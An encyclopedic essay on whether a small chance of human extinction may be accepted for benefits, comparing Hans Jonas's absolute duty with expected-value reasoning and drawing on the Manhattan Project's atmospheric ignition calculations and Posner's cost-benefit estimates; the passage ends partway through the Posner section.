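# Absolute duties to avert catastrophe and expected-value reasoning about advanced technology

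## The question: may a small chance of human extinction be traded for benefits?

Some technologies promise large benefits but carry a small chance of ending human life. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether anyone may accept such a chance, and on what terms. Some hold that no benefit can outweigh the duty to keep humanity in existence, a view best known from the work of the philosopher Hans Jonas. Others weigh extinction as they would any other outcome, and accept the risk if it is small enough for the benefit. Physicists in the United States faced this problem in 1942, when they had to work out whether an atomic bomb could set the atmosphere on fire.

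### The atmospheric ignition calculation

The first atomic bombs released energy by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium. Light nuclei release energy by fusing, but only at enormous temperatures. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, trace the worry to a 1942 meeting in Berkeley, where the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a fission explosion would be hot enough to start fusion in the air. If fusion in each layer of air heated the next layer to the same temperature, the reaction would spread around the planet. Wiescher and Langanke describe two reactions that the physicists considered, nitrogen nuclei fusing with one another and nitrogen fusing with the hydrogen in water vapour.

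Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory, took the idea seriously enough to travel to Michigan and tell Arthur Compton, his superior in the American wartime bomb programme, the Manhattan Project. Hans Bethe, who later ran the laboratory's theoretical division, checked the physics. *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023) reprints a 1991 interview in which Bethe recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". Bethe thought that Teller and Oppenheimer had both quickly come to agree.

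The best-known written calculation came after the first test. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set it out in a 1946 report that stayed classified until 1973, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. The report compares the rate at which fusion adds energy to very hot air with the rate at which radiation removes it. Nuclei pass energy to electrons through collisions, and the electrons radiate it as light, which escapes because air is transparent. A fire can spread only if fusion adds energy faster than radiation removes it. When the physicists did not know a quantity, they chose the most dangerous plausible value, and the losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature.

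In a comment that Horgan prints, the historian Alex Wellerstein puts the smallest ratio of energy losses to gains at about 1.6, which the physicists found uncomfortably low given what they did not know. That minimum occurs at tens of billions of degrees, far hotter than any weapon they had in mind could make the air. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the report also describes a second safeguard for larger bombs: in a big enough volume of hot air, light would scatter off the electrons and carry away still more energy. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller nevertheless ended by asking for further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

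Bethe (1946), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reached the same conclusion by comparing bombs with stars. He put the temperature of the air or water around an atomic bomb at about one million degrees and that of the centre of an ordinary star at about 20 million. Even in the sun, the carbon would take several million years to burn, far too slowly for an explosion. He therefore judged existing atomic bombs safe "by enormous margins" against igniting air, water or earth, but wanted a fresh check before any test of an improved bomb. Teller asked for one in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb, and according to Wellerstein the physicist Gregory Breit and his group reached essentially the same result.

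### Compton's limit

Accounts of the story usually include a number. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. In a passage quoted by Inside Science, she wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if calculation had put the chance of vaporising the earth above "approximately three in one million". She wrote that the calculated figure was slightly lower and the project continued.

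There are good reasons to doubt this. The article appeared fourteen years after the test, and Bethe believed that Buck, who had no scientific training, had completely misunderstood Compton. Philip Ball, writing in Nautilus, points out that many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and he wonders how much of the interview took place. The 1946 report doesn't support the figure either, because it calculates a ratio of energy lost to energy gained and never converts that ratio into a probability. Later writers have also misreported the number. Horgan, for example, gives it as one in three million, which is about nine times smaller. The limit is best taken as something Buck attributed to Compton, and nobody has shown that the Manhattan Project applied it as a safety standard.

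When the radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated the figure in 1975, Bethe answered that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He had earlier been more guarded, telling a Senate committee, according to Time, that ignition "seems extremely unlikely". David Hawkins, the project's official historian, also expressed different degrees of certainty. In his 1947 technical history, he wrote that ignition was impossible on grounds of "science and common sense". Decades later, according to Daniel Ellsberg's *The Doomsday Machine*, Hawkins told Ellsberg that the physicists had never confirmed by calculation, before the first test or the bombings of Japan, that the chance was zero. This later statement reaches us indirectly, through Ellsberg's book and a blog post that quotes it, *When Scientists Gambled with Mankind's Destruction* (2018).

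Wellerstein takes a middle position that fits the evidence fairly well. He does not accept all of Ellsberg's argument, but he suspects that Bethe, tired of the subject by 1991, was playing down how much concern had lingered in 1945. The physicists had strong grounds for confidence, and they were right, but they could not prove that their theory and arithmetic contained no relevant mistake. In 1946 Bethe allowed that some scientists might see a "remote chance" of an error in theoretical physics that would invalidate the prediction, though he thought the danger of nuclear war immeasurably greater.

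### Two questions in one case

Physicists worked out how likely the disaster was, but no measurement of nitrogen could settle whether any likelihood above zero would have been acceptable.

Bethe's reply to Dudley, that the risk was zero, settles the moral question only if there is no doubt about the calculation. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who worked on the physics of high pressures, raised the question in a letter to Bethe in March 1946, before the Navy's planned underwater bomb test. He conceded that he knew little nuclear physics, but wrote that to an outsider the argument for running even the slightest risk of so great a catastrophe looked very weak. Because he objected to any risk at all, a better estimate would have answered him only if it was exactly zero.

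Buck's article attributes both possible answers to Compton. He told her that it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Taken literally, that rules out the bomb however small the risk. But the article also has him setting a limit of three in a million, which permits the bomb if the chance of extinction is lower than that. The two views are inconsistent, unless the limit was a loose way of saying that three in a million is as good as zero.

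### The main terms

The *expected value* of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all is an expected loss of roughly 6,900 lives, not counting the generations that would never have been born.

Expected value can also account for doubt about a theory. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, describes a homeowner with two advisers. One adviser puts the chance of a ruinous fire at 1 in 10,000 a year and the other at 1 in 1,000. The homeowner gives the first a 60% chance of being right and the second 40%, which makes the overall chance of fire 0.046% a year. Insurance costs 200 dollars a year and would be worth 500,000 dollars after a fire, so its expected benefit is about 230 dollars a year. The homeowner should buy it,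 even though the more reassuring adviser seems more likely to be right. By the same reasoning, a physicist who is nearly certain that the air cannot burn still has to count the small chance of being mistaken.

*Lexical priority* means ranking options by one consideration first and using others only to break exact ties. The name comes from the dictionary, where every word that begins with *a* comes before every word that begins with *b*, whatever letters follow. A hospital that gave lexical priority to saving lives would choose whichever of two treatments led to fewer deaths, and would consider price only if the numbers of deaths were equal.

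An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or an equally permanent destruction of humanity's prospects. A burning atmosphere would qualify, but a war that killed hundreds of millions of people would not if the survivors could rebuild.

*Deep uncertainty* means that nobody can justify a single probability for the outcomes. A casino knows the odds of its roulette wheel, but nobody has comparable grounds for estimating the chance that a well-tested theory fails in conditions no experiment has reached.

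When costs and benefits fall in different years, economists also apply a *discount rate*, a yearly percentage that reduces the weight of later ones. At 5% a year, $100 of damage fifty years from now counts as about $9 today. One part of that rate, *pure time preference*, gives later welfare less weight only because it is later. With pure time preference alone, at 1% a year, a death a century from now counts for a little over a third of a death today.

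### A worked case

Suppose a society can either keep its present course or develop a new technology. The present course is safe and has a value of 100. The technology has a probability *p* of causing extinction, which has a value of 0; otherwise it produces an improved world with a value of 110. Everyone knows *p*. The numbers are illustrative.

The expected value of developing is

110 × (1 − *p*) + 0 × *p* = 110 × (1 − *p*).

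This is greater than 100 when 1 − *p* is greater than 10/11, so someone who maximises expected value will develop whenever *p* is below 1/11, or about 9.1%. Equivalently, success must be more than ten times as likely as failure, because success gains 10 and failure loses 100.

A person who gives lexical priority to securing humanity's existence compares the chances of survival first. The present course is safe, so this person rejects developing the technology whenever *p* is above zero, without considering the extra 10 units of value.

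| Probability of extinction, *p* | Expected value of developing | Choice by expected value | Choice under the lexical duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | Develop | Develop |
| 3 in a million | 109.9997 | Develop | Present course |
| 1% | 108.9 | Develop | Present course |
| 5% | 104.5 | Develop | Present course |
| 1/11 (about 9.1%) | 100 | Either | Present course |
| 10% | 99 | Present course | Present course |

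Maximising expected value is less reckless than its critics sometimes suggest. At a *p* of 10%, it rules out developing the technology, even though developing it would give the best result nine times out of ten. Rendall gives a medical example with the same odds, in which a drug has a 90% chance of clearing up a patient's acne and a 10% chance of killing the patient. A doctor who prescribed it would probably bring about the best outcome, but should not prescribe it when a safe drug would bring some relief.

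Both rules have uncomfortable implications. Maximising expected value means accepting a 5% chance of human extinction for a 10% improvement. The lexical duty is uncomfortable when *p* is very small. If *p* is exactly zero, the two options tie on survival, so the improvement breaks the tie and the society should develop. But if *p* is one in a trillion, the society must refuse, even if the improved world is worth a million instead of 110.

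Much depends on the assumption that the present course is safe. Compton and Oppenheimer did not think theirs was. They feared that German physicists would build the bomb first, and Nautilus reports that they saw no option but to press ahead while they tried to measure the risk of igniting the atmosphere. But the danger they feared from holding back was defeat by Nazi Germany, which would not have meant extinction. Under a strict lexical duty, that danger could not have justified any added chance of igniting the atmosphere, and Compton took the same view if he made the remark about slavery.

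The value of zero for extinction is also disputable, and changing it changes the threshold. If extinction has a value of −1,000, because it destroys far more than the present generation's welfare, developing is worthwhile only when *p* is below about 0.9%. At −1,000,000, the threshold is about one in 100,000. To get the limit of three in a million in Buck's article, one would have to value extinction at about −3.3 million, a loss some 333,000 times as large as the gain on offer. A person could therefore accept that limit because they think extinction is that bad, without believing in any absolute duty.

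Rendall argues that extinction would be a greater loss than any disaster in recorded history, but a finite one, so probabilities still matter. He contrasts this with Jonas's view that gambling with humanity's existence risks a potentially infinite loss for winnings that are generally finite. If the loss in the worked case is infinite, the threshold falls to zero, and maximising expected value forbids development at every *p* above zero, as the lexical duty does.

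## Jonas: humanity's existence may never be a stake

Hans Jonas (1903–1993) was a German-born Jewish philosopher. *The Heuristics of Fear* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015) reports that he studied with Martin Heidegger, left Germany in 1933, fought against Germany in the British army and later taught at the New School for Social Research in New York. He wrote on ancient religion and the philosophy of biology before turning to the ethics of technology. His fullest account of that subject is *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a "strong" normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, notes the book's influence on the German Green Party and quotes Jonas's recollection that members of all parties invoked his name in parliament.

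Jonas concluded that nobody may stake humanity's existence on an undertaking, however good the odds. In the worked case, he would keep the present course whenever *p* is above zero. But only some of his reasons support the full prohibition, and the rest support only caution.

### Power and foresight

Jonas first set out the argument in a lecture in Los Angeles in September 1972, which *Social Research* published the following year. *Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1972) claims that all earlier ethics assumed human action had a short reach. "Love thy neighbour", for example, concerns people who are alive at the same time and deal with one another. Jonas quotes a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* in which men plough the earth year after year and never wear it out. People could ruin a city, but others could build another, and nature carried on. Morality therefore required no special knowledge.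 Kant thought an ordinary person could see what was right without any science, and nobody blamed a well-meaning person for remote effects no one could have foreseen.

Modern technology has extended the reach of human action. Its effects spread over the whole planet and far into the future, and many are irreversible. They also accumulate, so each generation acts in conditions that earlier generations never faced, and past experience is a poor guide. Jonas infers a duty to make our knowledge of these effects match the scale of our power. He then argues that we can't fulfil this duty, because we can make things before we can predict what they will do. For example, a chemist can synthesise a compound in an afternoon, long before anyone can tell how a century of its use will affect the oceans. Jonas considers this ignorance itself "a reason for responsible restraint".

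So far this is an argument for caution. Someone could accept all of it and still act like Rendall's homeowner, who puts rough odds on the danger and buys insurance. To get from caution to an absolute prohibition, Jonas has to show that humanity's existence is unlike the other things people put at risk.

### The imperative and its ground

Kant's test of a moral rule is whether a person can consistently will that everyone follow it. A lying promise fails, because if everyone made such promises nobody would believe them. Jonas observes that this test can't protect the future, because there is no contradiction in the idea of humanity coming to an end, or of making people happy now in a way that leaves nobody to live later. He therefore proposes a new imperative, which he words in four ways. One requires the effects of an action to be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". Another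 is "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth".

Jonas addresses this prohibition to governments more than to individuals, since only collective action has effects on that scale. He also says that humanity ought to continue even if unhappiness always outweighed happiness and immorality always outweighed morality. Someone who valued humanity's survival only for the welfare of future people would have to regard extinction as an improvement if the future held more misery than happiness, but Jonas would still forbid it.

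In the later book, Jonas argues that humanity must exist because every duty presupposes someone able to bear it. People who neglect a particular duty can make amends, but if there are no people left, nothing in the world can be responsible for anything. In a passage that Franzini Tibaldeo quotes, Jonas calls the possibility of responsibility "of all objects of responsibility the first". He adds that humanity need not have earned its survival by its past record.

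This argument shows that there can be no responsibility without responsible beings, but not that their absence would be bad, since a lifeless planet would contain no neglected duties and nobody to regret them. Jonas needs a further premise, that a world with responsible beings is better than one without, and he takes it from his philosophy of biology. Living things have purposes, and even the simplest organism keeps itself going by exchanging matter with its surroundings. In Jonas's view, it affirms its own existence against death by doing so. He holds that the capacity to have purposes is good in itself and "infinitely superior to any purposelessness of being". Human beings are the only creatures who can take responsibility for the others, so if they disappeared, nobody would be left to protect everything else that has a purpose.

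### The heuristics of fear

Jonas called his method for finding out what needs protection the *heuristics of fear*. Ferguson points out that the Greek root of "heuristic" means "to discover", which is more important here than its common sense of a mental shortcut. Jonas thinks that people recognise evils more easily than goods. Few of us could define health precisely, but we know that we value it when a doctor looks worried. Similarly, he thinks we learn what we value in humanity by imagining its loss or distortion and noticing what repels us. He thinks fiction can help us do this, and gives the example of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, in which a government breeds and drugs its citizens into contentment.

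We fear for our own lives without prompting, but not for people who will live in three hundred years, because we neither love them nor share their fate. Jonas therefore sets out two preliminary duties. The first is to form an idea of the long-term effects of our actions, with the help of a science of long-range forecasting. The second is to let ourselves be moved by that idea.

Forecasts will often disagree, and Jonas says that in matters of this size the bad forecast should prevail over the good one. *The Imperative of Responsibility* gives several reasons. A large undertaking can fail in many more ways than it can succeed. People can accept many failures in small matters for the sake of an occasional success, but they can't accept any in irreversible ones. Evolution proceeds by small steps and never puts everything at risk at once, whereas technology takes large steps quickly. Technical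 developments also gather momentum, so a society that is free to begin one may not be free to stop it. Finally, the human capacities now at risk took evolution an immense time to produce, and we could not make them again.

Jonas worried most about the slow exhaustion and pollution of the planet by an entire way of life. He was less concerned about nuclear war, which he thought plain fear might well prevent. No single decision brings on the slower catastrophe, so it is harder to say who is placing the bet.

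### Action as a wager

The central argument comes in the book's second chapter. Jonas starts by observing that every action is partly a bet, since nobody fully controls the result. Strictly, people should bet only what is theirs, but lives are so entangled that a ban on ever risking other people's interests would forbid almost everything, including driving to work. Jonas therefore permits some risk to others, as long as it isn't reckless.

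He is much stricter about staking everything that another person has, above all their life. Nobody may do this for their own advantage, but a statesman may sometimes do it for the people he represents. Jonas accepts that a government can be right to resist an invader even though it may lose the war and the nation with it. A statesman may stake everything to prevent a supreme evil, such as enslavement, but not to win a supreme good, such as a golden age. Jonas's reason is that people can live without the supreme good but not with the supreme evil.

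Most large technical projects fail this test because they aim to improve a condition that people can already bear, as in the worked case, where a society that has 100 wants 110. But the distinction is less clear than Jonas suggests, because supporters of a new medicine or energy source can say that disease and poverty are already evils and that they are trying to rescue people from them. Jonas can correctly reply that humanity has lived with both throughout its history, so neither is a supreme evil for the species, though this offers little to the people who die of them.

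The statesman's excuse also fails when all of humanity is at stake. He could presume that his people consented to the danger because he was acting to preserve the life they shared, but nobody can presume that future generations consent to never existing. Jonas adds that humanity has no right to commit suicide, even if an individual may have one. *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) quotes his conclusion, from page 37, that the existence or essence of "man as a whole" must never become "a stake in the hazards of action". The remark about Nazi slavery that Pearl Buck attributed to Arthur Compton follows the same logic.

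Jonas's wager argument relies largely on the absence of consent, so it doesn't rule out a gamble with extinction that everyone alive has agreed to. No living person would have grounds for complaint, and if the gamble failed, there would never be any future people to complain. To forbid such a gamble, Jonas has to rely on his claim that humanity ought to exist. A reader who finds that claim obscure can still accept most of the wager argument, because no such agreement has ever existed.

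### Why the odds do not decide

A better estimate of *p* wouldn't change Jonas's answer, because he objects to placing the bet at all. A trustee who gambles with a child's inheritance does wrong even if the odds are excellent and he wins. Jonas judges bets on humanity's existence the same way, because he treats that existence as the condition for there being any obligations, not as a very large quantity of value to weigh against others. Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, accordingly writes that the probability of the worst case is "not decisive" for Jonas and that its mere possibility is enough.

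Jonas does talk about infinite amounts at one point, when he compares his argument with Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, argued that a finite life on earth is worth staking for a chance of eternal happiness. Jonas objects that a finite life is itself infinite compared with nothing at all, so Pascal's gambler could suffer an infinite loss too. This passage fits Rendall's reading of Jonas, in which extinction is a potentially infinite loss. But Jonas's prohibition doesn't need an infinite loss, just as the trustee's wrong doesn't depend on the inheritance being infinite.

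Jonas requires the danger to be a well-grounded possibility, not a fearful fantasy. Edward Teller's worry in 1942 would qualify because he named particular nuclei and a way for the reaction to spread, whereas a worry that the explosion might anger the gods would not. It is harder to say whether Teller's worry still qualified in 1946. Hans Bethe would have said that the calculations had removed its grounds, and Percy Bridgman that they had left room for error.

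Jonas gives no measure of what counts as "well-grounded", and this is a weakness in his position. If it means "likely enough", the prohibition has a probability threshold after all. If it means only that someone can describe a mechanism, the prohibition will cover a great many technologies.

### A duty or a "pragmatic rule"?

Readers disagree, with reason, about how absolute Jonas meant to be. In the preface to the English edition, he writes that the size of the stakes and the weakness of our forecasts lead to a "pragmatic rule" that gives prophecies of doom priority over prophecies of bliss. A pragmatic rule sounds like advice for people who lack information, which they could presumably drop if they knew more.

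Guillaume reads the imperative as absolute. He contrasts Jonas with the precautionary principle of environmental law, under which governments take provisional measures and revise them as scientists learn more. He says Jonas thought the uncertainty would never go away, and laid down an absolute obligation to the future. Dinneen puts more weight on Jonas's admissions that he was working without proof. When Jonas introduces the imperative, he says it is so far only an axiom. In an endnote he concedes that a related axiom, about the value of having purposes, is "somewhat of an argumentum ad hominem", because it exploits a preference his readers already have. Dinneen concludes that Jonas offered his axioms out of political urgency, not philosophical certainty.

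The text supports the absolute reading better than the phrase "pragmatic rule" suggests. On page 37 Jonas says that an ethical axiom *validates* the rule, and that axiom is the ban on staking humanity. So the practical rule about which forecast to believe depends on our ignorance, but the duty not to stake humanity does not. Dinneen's evidence concerns how firmly Jonas could establish that duty, and a person can hold an unconditional principle while admitting that they can't prove it.

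In the worked case, everyone knows *p*, so there are no rival prophecies and the pragmatic rule does not apply. Jonas therefore objects to developing the technology at a known risk of three in a million only because of the axiom. Someone who wants his caution without his absolutism can keep the rule and drop the axiom, which is roughly what Rendall does in defending Jonas on consequentialist grounds.

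### Existence or essence

The axiom protects the "essence" of humanity as well as its existence, which makes it considerably broader. Jonas had already asked for a future in which the world's inhabitants were "worthy of the human name". He was thinking of technologies that change people themselves, and discussed three of them.

- Biologists might slow ageing or stop it. A population that hardly died could hardly have children, and the world would lose people who see it for the first time.
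- Doctors might use drugs or electrodes to control behaviour, at first to relieve patients and later to make schoolchildren attentive or crowds peaceful.
- Geneticists might redesign future human beings according to standards that somebody would have to choose.

None of these need kill anyone. A drugged and contented population could go on for a million years, and someone who added up its pleasure might rate it highly. Jonas would say that it had lost the capacity for responsibility, which was the reason for wanting humanity to survive. The definition of existential catastrophe covers part of Jonas's concern, since permanently losing that capacity would plausibly destroy humanity's prospects. But his concern begins earlier, with each step that replaces a person's own judgment with a mechanism.

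This makes the duty richer but harder to apply. The meaning of extinction is clear, but people disagree about what is essential to humanity. Jonas himself admitted a bias against longer lives and said he was raising questions about them, not giving a verdict. An absolute prohibition needs a clear boundary, because whatever falls inside it can't be traded for anything. A ban on risking the human essence lacks the clear boundary that a ban on risking extinction has, so an advocate could use it to veto almost any change they disliked.

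### Dupuy: the catastrophe as a fixed future

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy took up Jonas's prophecy of doom in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (roughly, "For an enlightened doomsaying", 2002). Dupuy thinks Jonas and the advocates of precaution put too much weight on missing knowledge, because people often know a disaster is coming and still fail to believe it. He cites the philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled that a war with Germany had seemed to him both probable and impossible before August 1914, and quite natural after it broke out.

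Dupuy proposes that we reason as if the future were as fixed as the past and already contained the catastrophe, and ask how we should act in light of that. This picture of the future must be credible, and repellent enough to make people act. People ordinarily picture the future as a set of branches with the catastrophe on one of them, which makes it easy to suppose that we will take another.

If people respond and prevent the catastrophe, then it was never in the future, and they were wrong to treat it as fixed. Dupuy tries to solve this problem by leaving the future slightly uncertain. His model is nuclear deterrence, which he thinks kept the peace because both sides felt that an accident could draw them into war whatever they intended, so the disaster stayed real to them even while they avoided it.

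Jonas does not need to treat the catastrophe as fixed, as Dupuy does. His prophet warns of what will happen if people carry on, and hopes to be wrong. Dinneen quotes his remark that it would be unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards, since "to have been wrong may be their merit". Jonas also states which bets are forbidden, whereas Dupuy offers a way to make a danger believable. Dupuy's method is seriously limited as a guide to choice because, if two courses of action each carry some risk of extinction, treating both disasters as fixed does not show which course is safer.

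### Objections to the metaphysics

Many philosophers hold that no statement about what exists can establish what ought to exist. On this view, the fact that organisms struggle to survive doesn't show that their survival is good. Guillaume, who is sympathetic to Jonas, thinks the problem is instead that Jonas includes value in his description of nature from the beginning, so the argument risks being circular. Guillaume adds that Jonas wanted a rational metaphysics without religion but never really showed that one was possible. He sees a return to religious thought in Jonas's speculation about a diffuse inner life throughout all matter.

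Jonas anticipated this problem near the end of the 1972 lecture, where he writes that "here is where I get stuck, and where we all get stuck". He thought science had given people new powers while undermining the belief in objective values that they now needed to control those powers. He wondered whether any ethics could cope without the idea of the sacred and its "unqualified veto". But he thought nobody could have religious faith on demand, so ethics had to rest on reason.

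In the later book, Jonas replies that critics say facts contain no values because they have adopted the natural sciences' picture of the world, which leaves values out by design. On this view, the gap between fact and value is itself a metaphysical assumption. Dinneen similarly defends Jonas's axioms as an attempt to restore a balance that philosophy had lost through its long association with natural science.

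The reply is fair, but it shows only that Jonas's critics have premises of their own, not that his are true. His duty to humanity is then about as secure as other basic moral claims that people accept without proof, such as the claim that suffering is bad. That is a respectable standing for a moral principle, but this one is supposed to override every other consideration, and a person who is only fairly confident of it may hesitate to let it defeat everything else they believe.

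### Can anyone be obliged to fear?

Jonas says that we *ought* to fear for future generations. But we can't directly control our emotions, and many philosophers hold that nobody can have a duty to do what they can't do. Ferguson takes up this problem. When people say that someone ought to be afraid, they may mean that the danger is real, that fear would be useful, or that a good person would feel it. Ferguson argues that Jonas means all three and is also demanding that people actually bring the fear about.

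To make sense of this demand, Ferguson turns to Aristotle, who defined fear as a pain that comes from imagining a future evil. Aristotle also held that imagination is partly up to us, since we can picture things when we choose. A driver who once nearly crashed at a junction can deliberately recall it when approaching that junction again, and will drive more carefully. On Ferguson's reading, Jonas demands that we similarly picture the people who will live with the results of our choices as if they were close by, and let the picture affect us. People can do that, even if they can't guarantee the feeling that follows.

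This makes the demand coherent, but Ferguson doesn't think it shows that Jonas was right to make it. People may be able to take future generations seriously through argument alone. Jonas doesn't say how much fear he expects from children, or from others with little power to change anything. And frightened people sometimes freeze, despair or deny the danger. Jonas called fear a useful "first word" in the search for the good, not the last, but he gave little guidance on how to get from fear to sensible action. These objections weaken his claims about psychology more than his prohibition, because someone who has never felt afraid for people in the year 2500 could still refuse to bet humanity's existence.

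### Tyranny and the noble lie

The political chapters of *The Imperative of Responsibility* have drawn the harshest criticism. Jonas doubted that democracies would restrain themselves for the sake of people who don't yet exist and so can't vote. In 1972 he had remarked that "the non-existent has no lobby". In the book he considers whether a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny possessed of the right insights" might cope better, and whether leaders might have to deceive the public as Plato's rulers do with their "noble lie". The historian Richard Wolin, whom Ferguson quotes, accuses Jonas of flirting with "educational dictatorship". Dinneen reports that Marianna Gensabella Furnari calls the noble lie self-contradictory, because it uses coercion to impose a responsibility that should arise from freedom.

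Dinneen answers that these passages are an exercise in the heuristics of fear. On his reading, Jonas is trying to persuade people to accept restraint while they can still choose it, by describing the tyranny that an ecological collapse might force on them. Some of the text supports this reading. Jonas writes that the solution should come "freely if possible, compelled if necessary", and hopes that "the grim truth" may inspire the many as well as the few.

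Jonas's later statements are harder to reconcile with this defence. In his memoirs, which Ferguson quotes, he wrote that certain limits on freedom would be essential to survival, and complained that saying so exposed him to charges of authoritarianism, including one from the philosopher Karl Popper. He did not say that readers had mistaken a warning for a proposal. Elsewhere he called a temporary loss of outward freedom permissible for the sake of physical survival. Dinneen is probably right that Jonas wanted to avoid tyranny, but Jonas was also serious about accepting it as a last resort.

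The ban on staking humanity doesn't determine who should govern, and a democrat can accept it. But if survival takes priority over everything else, freedom and honesty must give way whenever they really conflict with it. The only limit within Jonas's theory is the clause about humanity's essence, since people who live permanently under deception and compulsion have lost much of the responsibility he wanted to preserve. That clause can rule out a lasting tyranny, but Jonas thought it allowed a temporary one.

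## Expected value: extinction is very bad, but it has a finite price

Someone who reasons by expected value can agree with Jonas that extinction would be the worst thing people could bring about, but unlike him, they think a small enough chance of it could be worth taking. A good defence of expected value here starts from rules for consistent choice, which apply even to a single decision. A more familiar defence is that gains and losses even out over many bets, as they do for an insurer, but it fails here because nobody could place another bet after losing one on extinction.

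### The four axioms

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms, we can assign numbers to the outcomes so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value. Li (2025) verified the theorem in *From Axioms to Algorithms* with a computer program that checks proofs, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject an axiom.

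- *Completeness.* Given any two options, the person prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
- *Transitivity.* Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Independence.* If two gambles share an outcome with the same probability, that outcome makes no difference to which gamble the person prefers.
- *Continuity.* If someone prefers A to B and B to C, there is some gamble between A and C that they find exactly as good as having B for certain.

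The usual argument for transitivity is the "money pump", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains. Suppose a collector prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. Starting with A, the collector will swap it for B, then B for C, and then pay a small sum to swap C for A. The collector ends up with the original item and less money, and a trader could repeat the process. Completeness is easier to doubt. *Decision Theory* questions whether people should be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty.

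The encyclopedia also shows how to derive the numbers from a person's preferences between gambles. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok must be 3/4. The numbers therefore reflect how much risk a person would accept to get one outcome rather than another. The theorem does not establish how bad extinction is, and two people who both satisfy the axioms could accept very different risks of it.

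### Continuity and the lexical duty

Jonas's prohibition conflicts with continuity. In the worked case, a person prefers the improved world to the present one, and the present one to extinction. Continuity requires that at some probability of extinction above zero, this person would find developing the technology as good as keeping the present course. If the three outcomes have values of 110, 100 and 0, that probability is 1/11.

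Under the lexical duty, no value of *p* leaves the person indifferent, because their preference flips as soon as *p* rises above zero.

Continuity requires only that someone accept some nonzero chance of extinction for the improved world, and it doesn't specify how large that chance must be. Someone who would accept at most a one-in-a-trillion chance satisfies the axiom just as well as someone who would accept 9%. The axiom only rules out treating extinction as infinitely bad.

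Giving up continuity doesn't make a person inconsistent in the way that breaking transitivity does. Lexical preferences are complete and transitive, so the collector's money pump doesn't work against them. The mathematician Melvin Hausner dropped continuity and developed a version of the theory for lexical preferences, which the online guide *VNM expected utility theory* also covers. Defenders of expected value therefore need another reason to think extinction has a finite price.

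### Risks that people already accept

Proponents of expected-value reasoning usually point to how people treat their own deaths. Most people think dying early would be among the worst things that could happen to them, but they still accept a small risk of a fatal crash when they drive across town for a better dinner. They wouldn't take that risk if they gave lexical priority to staying alive.

Economists infer a price from such choices. Suppose a worker accepts an extra $700 a year for a job that adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. Ten thousand such workers would together receive $7 million and could expect one death among them, so economists say that the *value of a statistical life* is $7 million. According to The Harvard Crimson, the economists Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy estimated this value in a 2003 paper from how much income people give up to reduce their risk of death.

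People don't put the same price on their lives at every level of risk. If a life is valued at $7 million, a person should accept about $1.2 million to play a round of Russian roulette, which carries a one-in-six chance of death. The American judge Richard Posner thought most people would want far more, perhaps billions. He also thought they would ask for nothing to bear a minuscule risk, because they find such small probabilities hard to grasp. This weakens the argument from everyday behaviour, because people who ignore a one-in-a-billion risk may not have thought about it.

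Jonas could also accept everything said about driving. He allowed people to take some risks with one another's lives, and a car crash leaves humanity in existence. In a world of eight billion people, if everyone separately runs a one-in-a-million risk of death, about 8,000 people die. If there is instead a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies together, each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same, but only the second danger threatens all later generations. That is a good reason to treat extinction as much worse than the same number of separate deaths, but it doesn't show that extinction is infinitely bad. It also doesn't answer Jonas's complaint about consent.

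### Posner's cost-benefit analysis

Posner tried to calculate the price in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). According to *The Big One* (Parson 2007), he discusses asteroid impacts, climate change, bioterrorism and a runaway reaction in a particle accelerator, and argues that all four deserve more attention than they receive. His method is to put a monetary value on the harm, multiply it by its probability, and compare the result with the cost of prevention.

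Reason reported a talk in which Posner gave the example of a plague attack that kills 100 million Americans. At $7 million a life, the deaths cost $700 trillion, and Posner added $300 trillion for suffering, for a total of $1 quadrillion. The federal government was then spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack. On these figures, that spending pays for itself if it lowers the yearly probability of the attack by two in a million.

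His price for human extinction is much harder to defend. The Mises Institute, which cites the figure to ridicule it, reports that he put the cost at $600 trillion. That is less than the cost he gave for the plague, and comes to under $100,000 for each person alive in 2004. At $7 million a life, the same population would be worth about $45 quadrillion, without counting future generations.

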